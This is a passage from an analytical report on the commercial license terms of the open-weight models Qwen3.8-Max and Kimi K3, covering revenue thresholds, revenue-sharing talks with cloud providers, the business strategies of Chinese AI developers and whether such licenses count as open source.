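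Many companies that offer assistants buy access to a model from a host instead of running it themselves. The Community License defines "Use" as a list of things a company may do with "copies of the Software," including hosting and fine-tuning. A company that only sends prompts to a host never has a copy, so its lawyers could argue that only the host needs a license. Alibaba could object that this lets a large competitor of Qoder run on its model without a license. The lawyers' argument fits the wording better, but it helps a company using Qwen3.8-Max only if that model's license defines use the same way.

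Moonshot's wording suggests the opposite. It exempts access through certified partners, which would have little purpose unless buying from an uncertified host counted as using the model. Either way, a coding-assistant company above Alibaba's threshold would be safer buying access from Alibaba's own cloud, because the license for the download does not govern that service.

### When outputs leave the company

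On a literal reading, a company loses the internal-use exemption once K3's output reaches a third party. Moonshot lists "outputs" separately from the software and its "underlying capabilities," which supports that reading.

It can still be hard to decide what counts as an output. If a support employee sends K3's suggested reply to a customer unchanged, the customer has received an output. If the employee reads the suggestion and then writes a different answer, that answer is much harder to call an output. The license has no guidance on suggested replies that an employee edits slightly.

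Large groups often run their AI systems in one subsidiary that serves the others. Those sister companies are probably not third parties under the K3 license, because Moonshot counts affiliates' businesses and revenue together with the licensee's, and it would be odd to treat the same companies as outsiders two clauses later. But the license defines the licensee as whoever obtains a copy, so it could be read more strictly. If sister companies are third parties, the subsidiary is operating Model as a Service, and its use of K3 is not internal. A group that relies on this structure therefore has good reason to get Moonshot's view in writing.

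### Modified models

The full Qwen weights take up about 4.89 terabytes, according to Vercel, so hosts have a strong reason to run a compressed copy. NVIDIA published one, *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-NVFP4* (2026), on August 27. As with the preview model, NVIDIA names its own agreement as the governing terms. But it cannot grant rights that Alibaba has reserved, so a host with $60 million in revenue still needs a license from Alibaba.

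The same terms apply to K3 and to fine-tuned versions of it, so a host above the threshold needs an agreement to sell access to either.

It is less clear whether a separate model trained on another model's answers counts as a derivative work. According to Fortune, the AI company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. If a company did the same with K3, the new model would contain none of K3's weights, so it would be hard to call it a derivative work.

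A large API seller could still need an agreement, because generating data for a commercial model is a commercial use of K3, whatever the legal status of the resulting model. The company could claim the internal-use exemption because the data never leave its premises. Moonshot could reply that the new model makes K3's "underlying capabilities" available to customers. That reply is convincing if the company trained its model mainly to imitate K3, but much less so if K3 supplied a small share of the early data.

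### Crossing the threshold after launch

A host might start selling K3 with $12 million in revenue and, a year later, pass $20 million. The host could argue that Moonshot requires an agreement "before using" the model, that its own use began lawfully, and that the license has no rule for companies that grow. Under this reading, a host would check its revenue only on the day it starts.

The alternative, and stronger, reading is that every new sale is a use, so the host needs an agreement before the next one. Moonshot counts revenue over any 12 consecutive months, not just those before launch. If one check at the start were enough, a startup could download K3 while small and keep selling it without an agreement after growing into a billion-dollar business. The host could reasonably reply that Moonshot wrote the license and could easily have included a rule for this situation. That might help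 the host negotiate time to sign, but it is a poor basis for continuing without an agreement.

A group can also come under the clause without growing its revenue. Suppose a retailer with $2 billion in sales runs a K3 chatbot for two years, then opens a cloud division that sells access to other developers' models. On the literal reading, the retailer, like the group with the travel-booking app, now needs Moonshot's agreement to keep the unchanged chatbot running, unless it switches to Moonshot's own service or a certified partner before the cloud division opens.

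## How much would a large provider pay, and who has agreed to?

Neither license sets a price, and the only percentage reported is for Kimi K3. Reuters' *China’s Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (2026) cites three people familiar with the talks, who said Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the revenue from K3-related services on the three companies' clouds. Sources had earlier described similar terms for other large users of the model. Alibaba had not settled on a percentage for Qwen3.8-Max in early August, and on August 26 Reuters wrote only that the company was seeking agreements with major users. Through early December, no news report appears to have given a rate for Qwen or named a company that had agreed to pay one.

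The 30% is a request made in negotiations, and "up to" suggests that some customers would pay less. Guo Tao, an investor interviewed in China News Weekly's *杨植麟，要跟美国巨头“算账”* (2026), considers 30% high for such a deal and expects it to be Moonshot's upper limit, not the final rate. AGI-Signal (2026) writes in *免费的代价*, an analysis on the Chinese business site TMTPost, that the industry had generally regarded 20% as the ceiling. Neither Guo nor AGI-Signal took part in the talks, but their views give a large cloud company reason to push for a lower rate.

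### The payment and what it does to profit

Suppose a host sells 1 trillion input tokens and 0.2 trillion output tokens a month. At Kimi K3's list price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, it would earn $6 million, and a 30% share would be $1.8 million. At Qwen3.8-Max's launch price of $2 and $6, it would earn $3.2 million from the same traffic, and a 30% share would be $960,000. The 30% figure comes from Moonshot's negotiations, and applying it to Alibaba is an assumption.

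Over a year, the K3 traffic would bring in $72 million and the Qwen traffic $38.4 million. A host with no affiliates or other income would therefore need an agreement if it sold only K3, but not if it sold only Qwen.

The host also has to pay for machines, electricity and staff. If running K3 costs 60% of sales, or $3.6 million a month, the host makes $2.4 million a month before the share and $600,000 after it, so a 30% charge on sales takes 75% of the profit. If costs were above 70% of sales, the host would lose money on K3 every month. The 60% is only an illustration, since real costs depend on the hardware and how busy the host can keep it.

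A contract could also apply the percentage to a smaller sum. Guo says the two sides might share the customer's whole payment, what remains after some direct costs, or only the part they assign to the model. China News Weekly gives the example of a customer who spends $100 on K3 through Amazon's cloud. Moonshot would get $30 if its 30% applied to the full amount, but $12 if Amazon first deducted $60 in computing costs and shared the remaining $40.

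The table applies both methods to the host with $6 million in monthly K3 sales and $3.6 million in costs.

| Rate | Paid to Moonshot, share of sales | Host's profit | Paid to Moonshot, share after costs | Host's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No share | $0 | $2.4 million | $0 | $2.4 million |
| 10% | $0.6 million | $1.8 million | $0.24 million | $2.16 million |
| 20% | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $0.48 million | $1.92 million |
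| 30% | $1.8 million | $0.6 million | $0.72 million | $1.68 million |

A 10% share of sales costs this host nearly as much as a 30% share of profit, so the percentage means little until the contract says what it applies to. A share of profit is safer for the host because it cannot turn a profitable month into a loss. It is riskier for Moonshot because a cloud company that owns its data centers decides how much of their cost to assign to K3, and would have an incentive to assign a lot. Moonshot would then need to check the host's costs as well as its sales.

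Alibaba probably has less room than Moonshot to ask for a large share of sales, because its model is cheaper and hosting costs do not fall with the price. Suppose hosting Qwen costs two-thirds as much as hosting K3, or $2.4 million a month for the same traffic. That is 75% of sales at the launch price, and a 30% share would leave the host with a monthly loss of $160,000. Customers would pay $2.4 million for this traffic on Alibaba's newer model, Qwen4-Max, so a host that matched that price would make no profit even if Alibaba asked for no share.

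Crossing the threshold at which payments begin could sharply reduce a host's profit. A host that earns $20 million a year, all from K3, makes a profit of $8 million if its costs are 60% of sales. Once it crosses the threshold and pays 30% of all its sales, its profit margin falls from 40% to 10%, and it would need $80 million in sales to make $8 million again. An agreement could avoid this by exempting the first $20 million or raising the rate in steps. The Kimi K3 License requires neither, so a growing host would have to ask for one of these terms.

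### Who could absorb the share

A host could try to pass the cost on to its customers. To keep its $2.4 million profit while paying 30% of sales, the host in the example would need about $8.6 million from the same traffic, which means raising K3's price by 43%, to roughly $4.29 per million input tokens and $21.43 per million output tokens. Moonshot would still sell the model for $3 and $15, so most customers would have little reason to stay with the host.

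Most hosts have kept to Moonshot's price, though 腾讯科技's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, an article from Tencent's technology news outlet, finds DigitalOcean slightly below it. The article argues that companies with different hardware costs would not normally arrive at such similar prices, but acknowledges that there is no evidence of Moonshot fixing them. A common revenue share could help explain the pattern, because it would give every host a similar cost. Hosts may also be copying Moonshot's price because it is the first figure a customer looks up. We can't tell from the prices alone who is paying Moonshot, or how much.

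The largest clouds could absorb a share most easily, because they sell much more than tokens. As China News Weekly points out, a customer who stays on a cloud for its choice of models also buys computing, storage, databases, networking and security. Suppose a customer spends $100 on K3 and $300 on other services. If the cloud keeps $10 of the K3 money after costs and Moonshot's share, and makes a 20% profit on the other services, its total profit is $70. Even if it earned nothing on K3, the cloud could still want to offer it, provided the customer would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

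That condition limits what Moonshot can ask for. Amazon Bedrock, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) platform for using AI models, also offers Claude, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen models. According to IT168's *月之暗面Kimi借助亚马逊云科技推进全球业务发展* (2026), it had Kimi K2.5 as well, and K2.5's license does not require a separate agreement. If customers who could not get K3 would choose another model on Bedrock, K3 brings Amazon little new business, and Amazon has little reason to give up 30% of the sale. Moonshot has a stronger position with customers who specifically want K3.

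Independent hosts have a harder choice, since tokens are most of what they sell. A host with very efficient software might cut its costs to 45% of sales and keep a 25% margin after paying out a 30% share of sales. A host with costs of 65% would keep only 5%, and one slow month could eliminate that profit. It might still offer K3 at almost no profit to attract customers for its other models, but otherwise it would do better to drop K3 and use its machines for a model with no license fee.

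Alibaba's license also covers coding and office assistants, for which revenue from the model is harder to define than for token sales. Tokens have a price for each model, but assistants often charge a monthly subscription. If a customer pays $20 a month for an assistant that uses Qwen3.8-Max for half of its requests, the revenue from the model could be $20, $10 or a smaller amount that excludes the value of the assistant's own software. At 30%, Alibaba would receive $6 under the first definition and $3 under the second.

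### The agreements with smaller companies

Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT services company, announced a revenue-sharing agreement with Moonshot in July. According to the announcement, as quoted by 腾讯科技, the two companies share the token revenue generated by Kimi models and other revenue from their collaboration. Chinasoft did not disclose how they divide it. This is the clearest public evidence that Moonshot has persuaded a company to share revenue, because it comes from one of the parties. But it is only a limited guide to the price of hosting, because an IT services company may mainly find customers and build systems for them, and "other revenue" suggests that the agreement covers more than the right to run a model.

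DigitalOcean's chief executive has confirmed a commercial deal with Moonshot, which the license requires for a cloud company of that size. DigitalOcean says, according to a summary by 腾讯科技, that it had to choose the hardware, adapt its software, optimize the model and check the results against Moonshot's benchmarks. It also supplies the computing, so a payment to Moonshot would be for permission to sell K3, and perhaps for technical help. Its slightly lower price suggests that the terms leave it some room to compete with Moonshot, though it may be accepting a thin margin to win customers.

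Moonshot has also signed revenue-sharing agreements with some smaller cloud platforms, according to Reuters's sources, who gave no names or rates. The host Together AI is an obvious candidate. It announced a strategic partnership with Moonshot in late July to run Kimi models on its own American infrastructure and carry Moonshot's future open-weight models. The partnership may well include a revenue share, but 腾讯科技's report mentions no financial terms, so this is unconfirmed.

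These deals could bring Moonshot substantial income without it having to buy the computers that hosts use to run the model. AGI-Signal puts Moonshot's annualized revenue at more than $300 million in mid-June, before K3 came out. The host in the example would pay $21.6 million a year at the full 30%, about 7% of that revenue.

### The talks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google

The talks with the three American clouds were at an early stage when Reuters reported them on August 26, and they might have ended without a deal. One source said the companies still had to settle how to split the revenue, what data Moonshot could see and how to audit token use. Microsoft, Google and AWS declined to comment, and Moonshot did not respond. Reuters said a deal could be the first big revenue-sharing pact between a Chinese AI company and a major American cloud. The talks were taking place under political pressure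 from Washington.

Less than four weeks later, K3 was available on Amazon Bedrock. *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (吕, 2026), a September 21 news brief from the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, reports that the rumored revenue-sharing arrangement had taken effect. Under this arrangement, a cloud company lists Kimi on its platform and shares revenue with Moonshot based on customer usage. The brief gives no percentage.

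Amazon probably signed an agreement, since it would otherwise be breaching the license. The evidence that it agreed to share revenue is weaker. 吕 does not name a source for the terms or quote Amazon. 钛媒体's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* appeared eleven minutes earlier with much of the same wording, so the two briefs probably draw on the same information and do not confirm each other. A fixed fee or a minimum payment would be just as consistent with K3's appearance on Bedrock.

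The only American listing 钛媒体 reports is Amazon's, though it also writes that a Chinese developer is now supplying the world's three major clouds on revenue-sharing terms. No similar agreement with Microsoft or Google seems to have been announced by early December, so the outcome of those talks is unknown.

Microsoft's customers could already get K3 from the host Fireworks AI, which was offering it through Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (July 30, 2026). IBM has a comparable arrangement. According to *Kimi也要“入关”了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 字母榜, IBM and Together AI signed a multi-year, $240 million agreement to build computing clusters for inference on IBM's cloud, and Together's models include Kimi. A large cloud company can use such a partner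 to offer K3 while it negotiates, so it has less need to accept Moonshot's terms quickly. But the customer's payment may then have to cover the cloud company, the host and Moonshot.

According to both Chinese briefs, Alibaba Cloud has reached a similar arrangement with Moonshot for K3. If so, Alibaba is sharing revenue with another developer while asking large providers to share theirs for Qwen3.8-Max. But the deal is a poor guide to what an unrelated company would accept, because Alibaba has invested in Moonshot and benefits in part when Moonshot's income grows.

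### What counts as revenue from the model

A host that sells K3 only by the token can calculate its revenue from its invoices. AGI-Signal explains that this is much harder for AWS or Microsoft because large customers sign annual contracts, receive discounts, reserve computing capacity in advance and buy several AI products together. K3 may be one small part of a contract worth tens of millions of dollars.

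Suppose a company commits to spending $40 million a year with a cloud provider and gets 20% off everything. Its use of K3 would cost $5 million at list prices. The provider could report K3 revenue of $5 million, or $4 million after the discount. If it had included K3 at no extra charge to win the contract, it could report nothing. With a 30% share, Moonshot would receive $1.5 million, $1.2 million or zero for the same use. Moonshot would presumably insist on a minimum price for calculating its share, and the provider would resist paying a percentage of money it never received.

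Reserved capacity has no price per token. A customer might pay $1 million a month for machines that run both K3 and a smaller model. If K3 handles 60% of the tokens but takes up 90% of the computing time, its revenue is $600,000 when divided by tokens and $900,000 when divided by computing time. At 30%, Moonshot would receive $90,000 more a month under the second method. If the customer leaves the machines idle for part of the month, the contract also has to specify whether that time counts as K3 revenue.

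A fixed fee for each million tokens would avoid many of these arguments. At 30% of the list price, it would be $0.90 for input and $4.50 for output, whatever the customer paid. 吕's description of a split based on usage could refer to such a fee, although it could equally mean an ordinary percentage of token sales. Under a fixed fee, the host bears the whole cost of any discount. If the host in the earlier example took 10% off its K3 prices, its monthly sales would fall to $5.4 million. A 30% share of those sales would be $1.62 million, leaving a profit of $180,000, while the fixed fee would still be $1.8 million, leaving no profit.

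### Counting tokens without exposing customers

Cloud companies already count the tokens customers use so they can bill for them. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026) describes records of token counts and spending for each OpenAI model on Bedrock, and says customers have the same controls for other models on the platform. Producing a monthly total for K3 should therefore be easy, but giving Moonshot a way to check it is harder.

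Moonshot can count every request on its own service, but not requests to K3 on another company's machines. For those, it would have to rely on the host's report, and even an honest host could leave out free trials, internal use or a fine-tuned version sold under another name. To find such omissions, Moonshot would want more detailed records, which could reveal which companies use K3, how much they use it and what discounts they get. A cloud company would not want to give that information to a supplier that also sells directly to the same customers.

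The prompts and answers are more sensitive still. When Qwen and DeepSeek models arrived on Bedrock, SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that AWS does not share either with the models' developers. An audit of payments should not require an exception, since counting tokens does not depend on their content. But Reuters' source listed data access separately from the auditing of token use, so Moonshot may also want information for other purposes, such as finding out where K3 performs badly. A cloud company would find such access much harder to accept than a count of tokens.

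An independent auditor could examine the detailed records and report only the totals and any errors to Moonshot. The two sides would still have to agree on who pays for the audit, how far back it can go and what happens when the count is wrong. Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants* (2026) describes data access and usage checks as bigger uncertainties than the percentage itself. That is plausible for a large cloud, which could pay 30% of a small product's sales more easily than it could explain to its customers why a supplier had seen their records. For an independent host with a 35% margin, the percentage would still decide whether K3 was worth selling.

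## Why did Alibaba start charging when some rivals do not?

Alibaba's executives have talked to investors about open models but haven't explained why large sellers need a separate license for Qwen3.8-Max, so any explanation is an inference from how the company makes money and whom the clause affects. Most likely, Alibaba wanted open weights to bring wide use but did not want to give its flagship model free to rival cloud providers and makers of rival assistants. License income would be small for a company of Alibaba's size, though such income could matter a great deal to Moonshot.

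### Who earns money from an open model

A developer pays to train a model before it can sell any tokens. Other companies that host the model have no training costs to recover, so they can charge less than the developer and still make a profit. A popular open-weight model also attracts more of these hosts, so popularity does not reliably bring the developer more income.

In October 2026 the research institute Epoch AI published figures on how this works out on OpenRouter, the marketplace for AI models. Lee (2026), in *Дар всему человечеству*, a Russian translation of a South China Morning Post article, reports that DeepSeek received only about 8% of what OpenRouter's customers spent on its models. Other hosts took the rest. (Alibaba owns the newspaper, but the measurements are Epoch AI's.)

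After Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, released the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash in August, it lost most of the model's use on OpenRouter to other providers in about three weeks. The day after the release, 12 providers offered the model there. Twenty days later, 26 did, and eight of them charged less than Zhipu. Total use of the model rose by 17% over that period, but Zhipu's share of the tokens fell from 88% to 22%, so it served about 71% fewer tokens. Total use would have had to quadruple for Zhipu to serve as many tokens as before at its new share.

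These figures show developers in their weakest position, because OpenRouter makes it easy to compare prices and change hosts, and the figures exclude customers who buy directly from DeepSeek or Zhipu. But OpenRouter matters to Chinese developers, whose models handled more than 60% of its tokens by mid-2026, according to AGI-Signal.

A revenue share can let a developer recover a model's cost from much less customer spending. Suppose a model costs $100 million to develop, and the developer keeps 40 cents of every dollar of its own sales after paying for computing. If it makes only 8% of all sales of the model, it earns 3.2 cents per dollar customers spend, so they must spend about $3.1 billion for it to recover the $100 million. If the other hosts paid it 30% of their sales, it would earn 30.8 cents per dollar, and customers would need to spend only about $325 million. With a 10% share, they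 would need to spend about $806 million. The real gain would be smaller, because small hosts pay nothing under Alibaba's and Moonshot's terms and some large ones would drop the model.

Outside hosts also help a developer that is short of chips. American export controls have restricted Chinese laboratories' access to advanced chips since 2022. Chan, an expert interviewed by Scientific American, argues that releasing the weights lets a laboratory reach customers through computers that other companies have already bought. This fits Moonshot, which can earn from K3 abroad without building data centers there. Alibaba has its own data centers, so it needs outside hosts less and has more business to lose to them.

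Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, finds that selling answers from text models brings in little money inside China and that developers increasingly depend on foreign demand. Foreign hosts also matter, then, because American clouds already have many of those customers.

### Goldman's "paid weights"

In July 2026 Goldman Sachs suggested that Chinese developers could charge cloud platforms for hosting their models and still let anyone download the weights. The bank called this "paid weights" and named Moonshot and Zhipu as candidates (Dina, 2026, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*). Goldman also expected more Chinese models to come with community licenses that set terms for commercial use, according to a report quoted in Ugebrev's *Stor analyse fra Goldman her er de bedste AI modeller*.

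Dina's article, published on July 28, describes K3 as free for anyone to host, but Moonshot had released the weights a day earlier with a clause on large hosts. Alibaba followed in August and called its second license a Community License. Zhipu instead released GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT license on August 26.

Goldman also thought that the revenue these developers disclose probably understates how widely customers use their models and how much the models could earn, which fits the OpenRouter figures. But some of that use exists because the weights are free, and it would disappear if hosts had to pay.

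### From a limit on users to a limit on revenue

Alibaba put a condition on its largest users from the beginning. According to Huxiu, the first Qwen license, in 2023, had a limit of 100 million monthly users. Alibaba Cloud kept that limit in its September 2024 license for Qwen2.5-72B.

A limit on users affects popular consumer apps but rarely affects companies that host models. A cloud company with 20,000 business customers could have sold $500 million of access to Qwen2.5-72B a year and stayed far below the limit of 100 million users, at least if only its own customers count. The 2024 license also required anyone who released a model trained on Qwen's outputs to display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen." At the time, Alibaba seems to have cared more about getting credit and having a say over giant apps than about income from hosting.

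Alibaba later moved many of its open models to Apache 2.0, according to Huxiu because it wanted a larger developer community. From January 2025, it sold its new Max models only as a service.

Competition probably pushed Alibaba to release its flagship model. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* points out that Moonshot and Zhipu took turns leading the open-weight field while Alibaba kept its best models to itself. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max in Shanghai within days of Kimi K3's debut. It had never released the weights of a Max model, so its realistic alternative to the August license may have been to keep this one closed too, rather than to release it without a charge.

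Alibaba returned to its earlier practice with Qwen4-Max in November. Customers can use the model only through Alibaba's cloud and products such as QwenWork and Qoder, according to a post on a Korean forum for AI developers, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Alibaba will release small and medium Qwen4 models openly later, according to 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*.

One guess is that Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max because the model is more efficient. It uses 71 billion parameters for each token, compared with 95 billion in Qwen3.8-Max, so it needs roughly a quarter less computation. Publishing the weights would have given rival hosts the same saving. Another guess is that Alibaba found few large hosts willing to sign a license agreement.

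### What Alibaba told investors

On a results call on August 20, eight days after Alibaba published the weights, chief executive Eddie Wu said a thriving community around open models increases demand for Alibaba's cloud, according to StatementDog's transcript, *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. Alibaba (2026) made the same argument in its results summary, *Alibaba's Full-Stack AI Accelerates Monetization*, and reported more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen models. Nobody on the call mentioned the license terms.

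Wu's argument explains why Alibaba releases weights, but not why it attaches conditions to the license. When an analyst later asked how the spread of open models would affect profits, an Alibaba executive replied that hosting other developers' models earns about the same gross margin as hosting Qwen. Gross margin here excludes the cost of developing the model. If other clouds have similar economics, a rival can host Qwen at much the same margin as Alibaba without having paid to train it. The rival may also sell the customer storage and databases. Open weights therefore help Alibaba's cloud only if enough people who try Qwen end up using that cloud, and a clause on large hosts makes it harder for rivals to win them first. Alibaba's executives did not draw this conclusion themselves.

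The company's accounts show a similar split between building models and hosting them. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports that in the quarter to September 2026, the cloud division made an adjusted profit of 8.8 billion yuan, while the division that develops the models and runs the Qwen apps lost 10.5 billion. Together they lost about 1.7 billion yuan. Training is only one cause of the model division's loss, which Alibaba also attributed to the cost of running the Qwen app.

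License fees would barely reduce that loss. Suppose large hosts sold $100 million of Qwen3.8-Max a year and paid Alibaba 30%. That $30 million, about 200 million yuan at the exchange rate in Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026), would cover less than two days of the division's losses. For Moonshot, $30 million would be a tenth of the annualized revenue it had reached by mid-June. Moonshot has also filed confidentially for a Hong Kong stock listing, AGI-Signal reports. Revenue-sharing deals would help it show investors a lasting source of income.

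Payment is therefore a convincing main motive for Moonshot but a less convincing one for Alibaba. Reuters reported that Alibaba planned to ask for a revenue share, but the company could want that money and still care more about where customers run the model.

Alibaba says it cannot meet all the demand for its computers, which weakens the argument about protecting its cloud. In his prepared remarks on November 19, transcribed in 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会* (2026), Wu said he expected global demand for computing to exceed supply for several years. While its machines are full, Alibaba loses little when another cloud serves a customer it had no room for. The clause makes more sense as protection for later years, when Alibaba expects to have much more capacity. Wu gave no reason in his remarks for the license or for keeping Qwen4-Max closed.

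In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) offers a broader explanation for China's free models, comparing them with the telecom strategy of the equipment maker Huawei: give away the weights, sell the technology around them and make customers dependent on it. Her explanation fits Wu's account of why open models are good for the cloud, but it explains the free small models better than the restriction on the flagship. A company that wanted its technology everywhere would normally welcome the largest distributors. The restriction fits this strategy only if Alibaba expects some customers to come to its own cloud when they can't get Qwen3.8-Max from their usual one.

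### A free small model and a restricted flagship

Huxiu sees the free 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model as a way to draw developers into Alibaba's ecosystem. A developer who learns to use the small model may later pay for the large one.

Alibaba also has less to gain from restricting a small model. People can run it on their own computers, so there is less hosting income for Alibaba to share in, and the company would struggle to track everyone who used it. Few companies can run the flagship at scale, and those that sell access to it have to advertise, so Alibaba can find them.

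Alibaba put its strictest terms on Flash-Next, the preview of Qwen4's design, rather than on the flagship, so model size doesn't fully explain the terms. Alibaba may have wanted developers to test the design without letting competitors build businesses on it before its own Qwen4 models were ready.

The clause on AI Work Assistants has a clearer commercial purpose. Its two examples, Qoder and QwenWork, are the products that a rival could use Alibaba's own model to compete with. Alibaba launched QwenWork in August, and Wu told investors that he expected such assistants to become another source of growth.

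On the same call, an executive called selling models through APIs a "short-term transitional approach." He expected AI companies eventually to earn far more by delivering finished products and results. This was his personal opinion, and he said others inside Alibaba disagreed. Still, if part of the management thinks assistants will be worth more than tokens, it makes sense that Alibaba's license covers both.

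Moonshot's license covers only the sale of access to models and does not apply to most coding assistants. More than 70% of Moonshot's revenue came from its API, according to AGI-Signal. Each developer restricted the kind of business it earns money from or expects to earn money from.

### What other developers chose

The other major Chinese developers also need to earn money from models that anyone can download. The table combines their license terms with information from Huxiu and AGI-Signal about their income.

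| Model | What a large host needs | How the developer mainly earns money from AI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Nothing beyond the MIT notice | Its own API |
| Zhipu GLM-5.3-Flash | Nothing beyond the MIT notice | Its own API |
| MiniMax M3 | Permission once the product earns over $20 million a year | Apps, its own API and custom models |
| Kimi K3 | An agreement once group revenue passes $20 million | Its own API, plus payments from some hosts |
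| Qwen3.8-Max | A license once group revenue passes $50 million | Cloud computing |

DeepSeek released new V4-Pro weights under the MIT license on August 13 and raised its API prices the same day. At peak hours, the price of a million output tokens rose from 6 yuan to 27. Releasing the weights while charging more for the API can work if DeepSeek runs the model more cheaply than anyone else, or if its service is good enough that customers will pay extra. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that outsiders could not match its costs, according to leaked notes that Huxiu cites.

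Lee reports that DeepSeek's gross margin is 70% to 80%, which supports the claim that its costs are low. (The Russian text calls this growth in gross profit, but the numbers make sense only as margins.) But low costs did not stop other hosts from taking most of the spending on OpenRouter, and DeepSeek's price increase gave them more room to undercut it. A host with costs of 10 yuan per million output tokens would have lost 4 yuan at DeepSeek's old price. At peak hours it can now charge 15 yuan, earning a profit of 5 yuan while being 44% cheaper than DeepSeek.

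DeepSeek may need the income less. Asia Society describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model, so its example is of limited use to a company like Alibaba, which has to satisfy shareholders.

**Zhipu** changed its mind in the same way as Alibaba. It allowed only noncommercial research with its first ChatGLM model, then allowed commercial use after registration, and has released its open flagships under MIT since GLM-4.5. According to AGI-Signal, this is because Zhipu sells its own API and treats free weights as a cheap way to find customers for it.

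Huxiu puts the API at 26% of Zhipu's revenue in 2025, when the company still earned most of its money by installing models on customers' own premises. In the first half of 2026, the API brought in 825 million yuan, which AGI-Signal puts at 86.5% of revenue.

AGI-Signal also puts the annualized revenue of Zhipu's model service at $1 billion in early July, which is harder to reconcile with that total. The $1 billion figure equals about 560 million yuan a month, or two-thirds of what the API earned in the previous six months. Either sales rose very fast at the end of June, or the annualized figure includes orders that Zhipu had not yet recorded as revenue. The half-year total is the safer guide to what Zhipu has earned.

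Zhipu's approach works if free weights bring customers to its API faster than other hosts take them away. It raised API prices by 83% in the first quarter of 2026, and use still grew by 400%, which suggests that many customers were not simply looking for the cheapest host. The OpenRouter figures for GLM-5.3-Flash are discouraging, though. Zhipu's gross margin on the API was only 24.6% in the first half of 2026, up from 18.9% in 2025, so it has to sell a lot of tokens to pay for the next model.

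Zhipu may also receive money from a large host without using a restrictive license. Amazon added GLM-5.3 to its Bedrock platform in October, and Lee cites a Chinese report that Amazon will share revenue with Zhipu according to use. If GLM-5.3 has an MIT license like Zhipu's earlier flagships, Amazon did not need permission and must be paying for something else. That could be help with running the model and early access to the next one, which DigitalOcean's chief executive said are part of its partnership with Moonshot, according to Huxiu. A developer can sell these under any license, but without a restrictive one it can't stop a host from declining them and running the model anyway.

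**MiniMax** started with much stricter terms than Alibaba. In April 2026 it released M2.7 under a license that barred all commercial use without its written approval. Two months later it relaxed the terms for M3. Products that earn up to $20 million a year need only display "Built with MiniMax M3" and send the company one notice. Huxiu reports that some users thanked MiniMax for listening, while others still found its definition of commercial use vague.

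The quick change suggests that M2.7's terms put off more developers than MiniMax could accept losing. Its revised approach depends on M3 being good enough that developers accept the paperwork rather than use an MIT-licensed model. It also depends on product makers reporting their sales honestly, since outsiders cannot easily see what one product earns.

MiniMax also sells its expertise directly. HUMAIN, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, commissioned MiniMax to build an Arabic model based on M3 and released it in September. This work earns money no matter who hosts M3, but MiniMax has to find a new customer for each project.

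### The precedent from database software

Software companies faced the same problem before AI developers did. Huxiu points out that MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp have changed their licenses since 2018 because cloud companies were selling their free software as a service. MongoDB makes a database, Elastic makes the search engine Elasticsearch, and HashiCorp makes tools for managing cloud computers.

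A large host may prefer to build a substitute rather than accept new license terms. After MongoDB changed its license in 2018, Amazon introduced its own database that works with many programs written for MongoDB. After Elastic changed its license in 2021, Amazon took the last version of Elasticsearch with a permissive license and developed it into a separate version, or fork, called OpenSearch. HashiCorp's license change in 2023 led other companies to fork its Terraform tool as OpenTofu. Some users moved to the forks. Elastic added an open-source license again in 2024, but by then Amazon had its own product.

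Outsiders can maintain a fork of a software project because programmers can fix errors and add features one at a time, and many companies can share the work. Outsiders can also fine-tune a model's weights, but this is unlikely to make a 2026 model competitive in 2027. That normally takes a new training run, which requires chips, data and research. Even a leading company that keeps its weights closed has trouble recovering this expense. According to Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable*, OpenAI probably did not earn back the cost of developing GPT-5 in the four months before its successor arrived.

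MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp changed the terms of products that many companies already depended on, and the earlier permissive versions gave forks a starting point. By contrast, no permissive version of a Max model exists, so nobody can fork one. Alibaba also took nothing away from existing hosts of its flagship, so it had less reason to expect the anger that HashiCorp met.

Both differences strengthen Alibaba's position, but models lose value much faster than databases. A company may keep the same database for a decade, while Alibaba replaced Qwen3.8-Max after fifteen weeks. A large host that disliked the terms in August could offer another model and wait.

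## Is a model with these terms still open source, and does EU law treat it as such?

Neither Qwen3.8-Max nor Kimi K3 is open source as most software developers use the term, because some companies need permission before they can use the models commercially. Both licenses very probably also fail the EU's own legal test for open-source AI. Failing it may make no legal difference for Qwen3.8-Max, since the EU gives no open-source exemption to the most powerful models. It matters more for Flash-Next, the much smaller preview model.

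### The test for software

The usual standard for open source is *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) from the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit. The license's clause on separate agreements conflicts with several of the definition's ten criteria.

The license conflicts most clearly with criterion 6, which bars a license from restricting use in a specific field. Selling access to models and selling coding assistants are both fields of business. Criterion 7 requires that everyone who receives the program have the same rights without signing an additional license. This counts against the objection Alibaba could raise, that it forbids nothing and only asks large companies to get in touch first.

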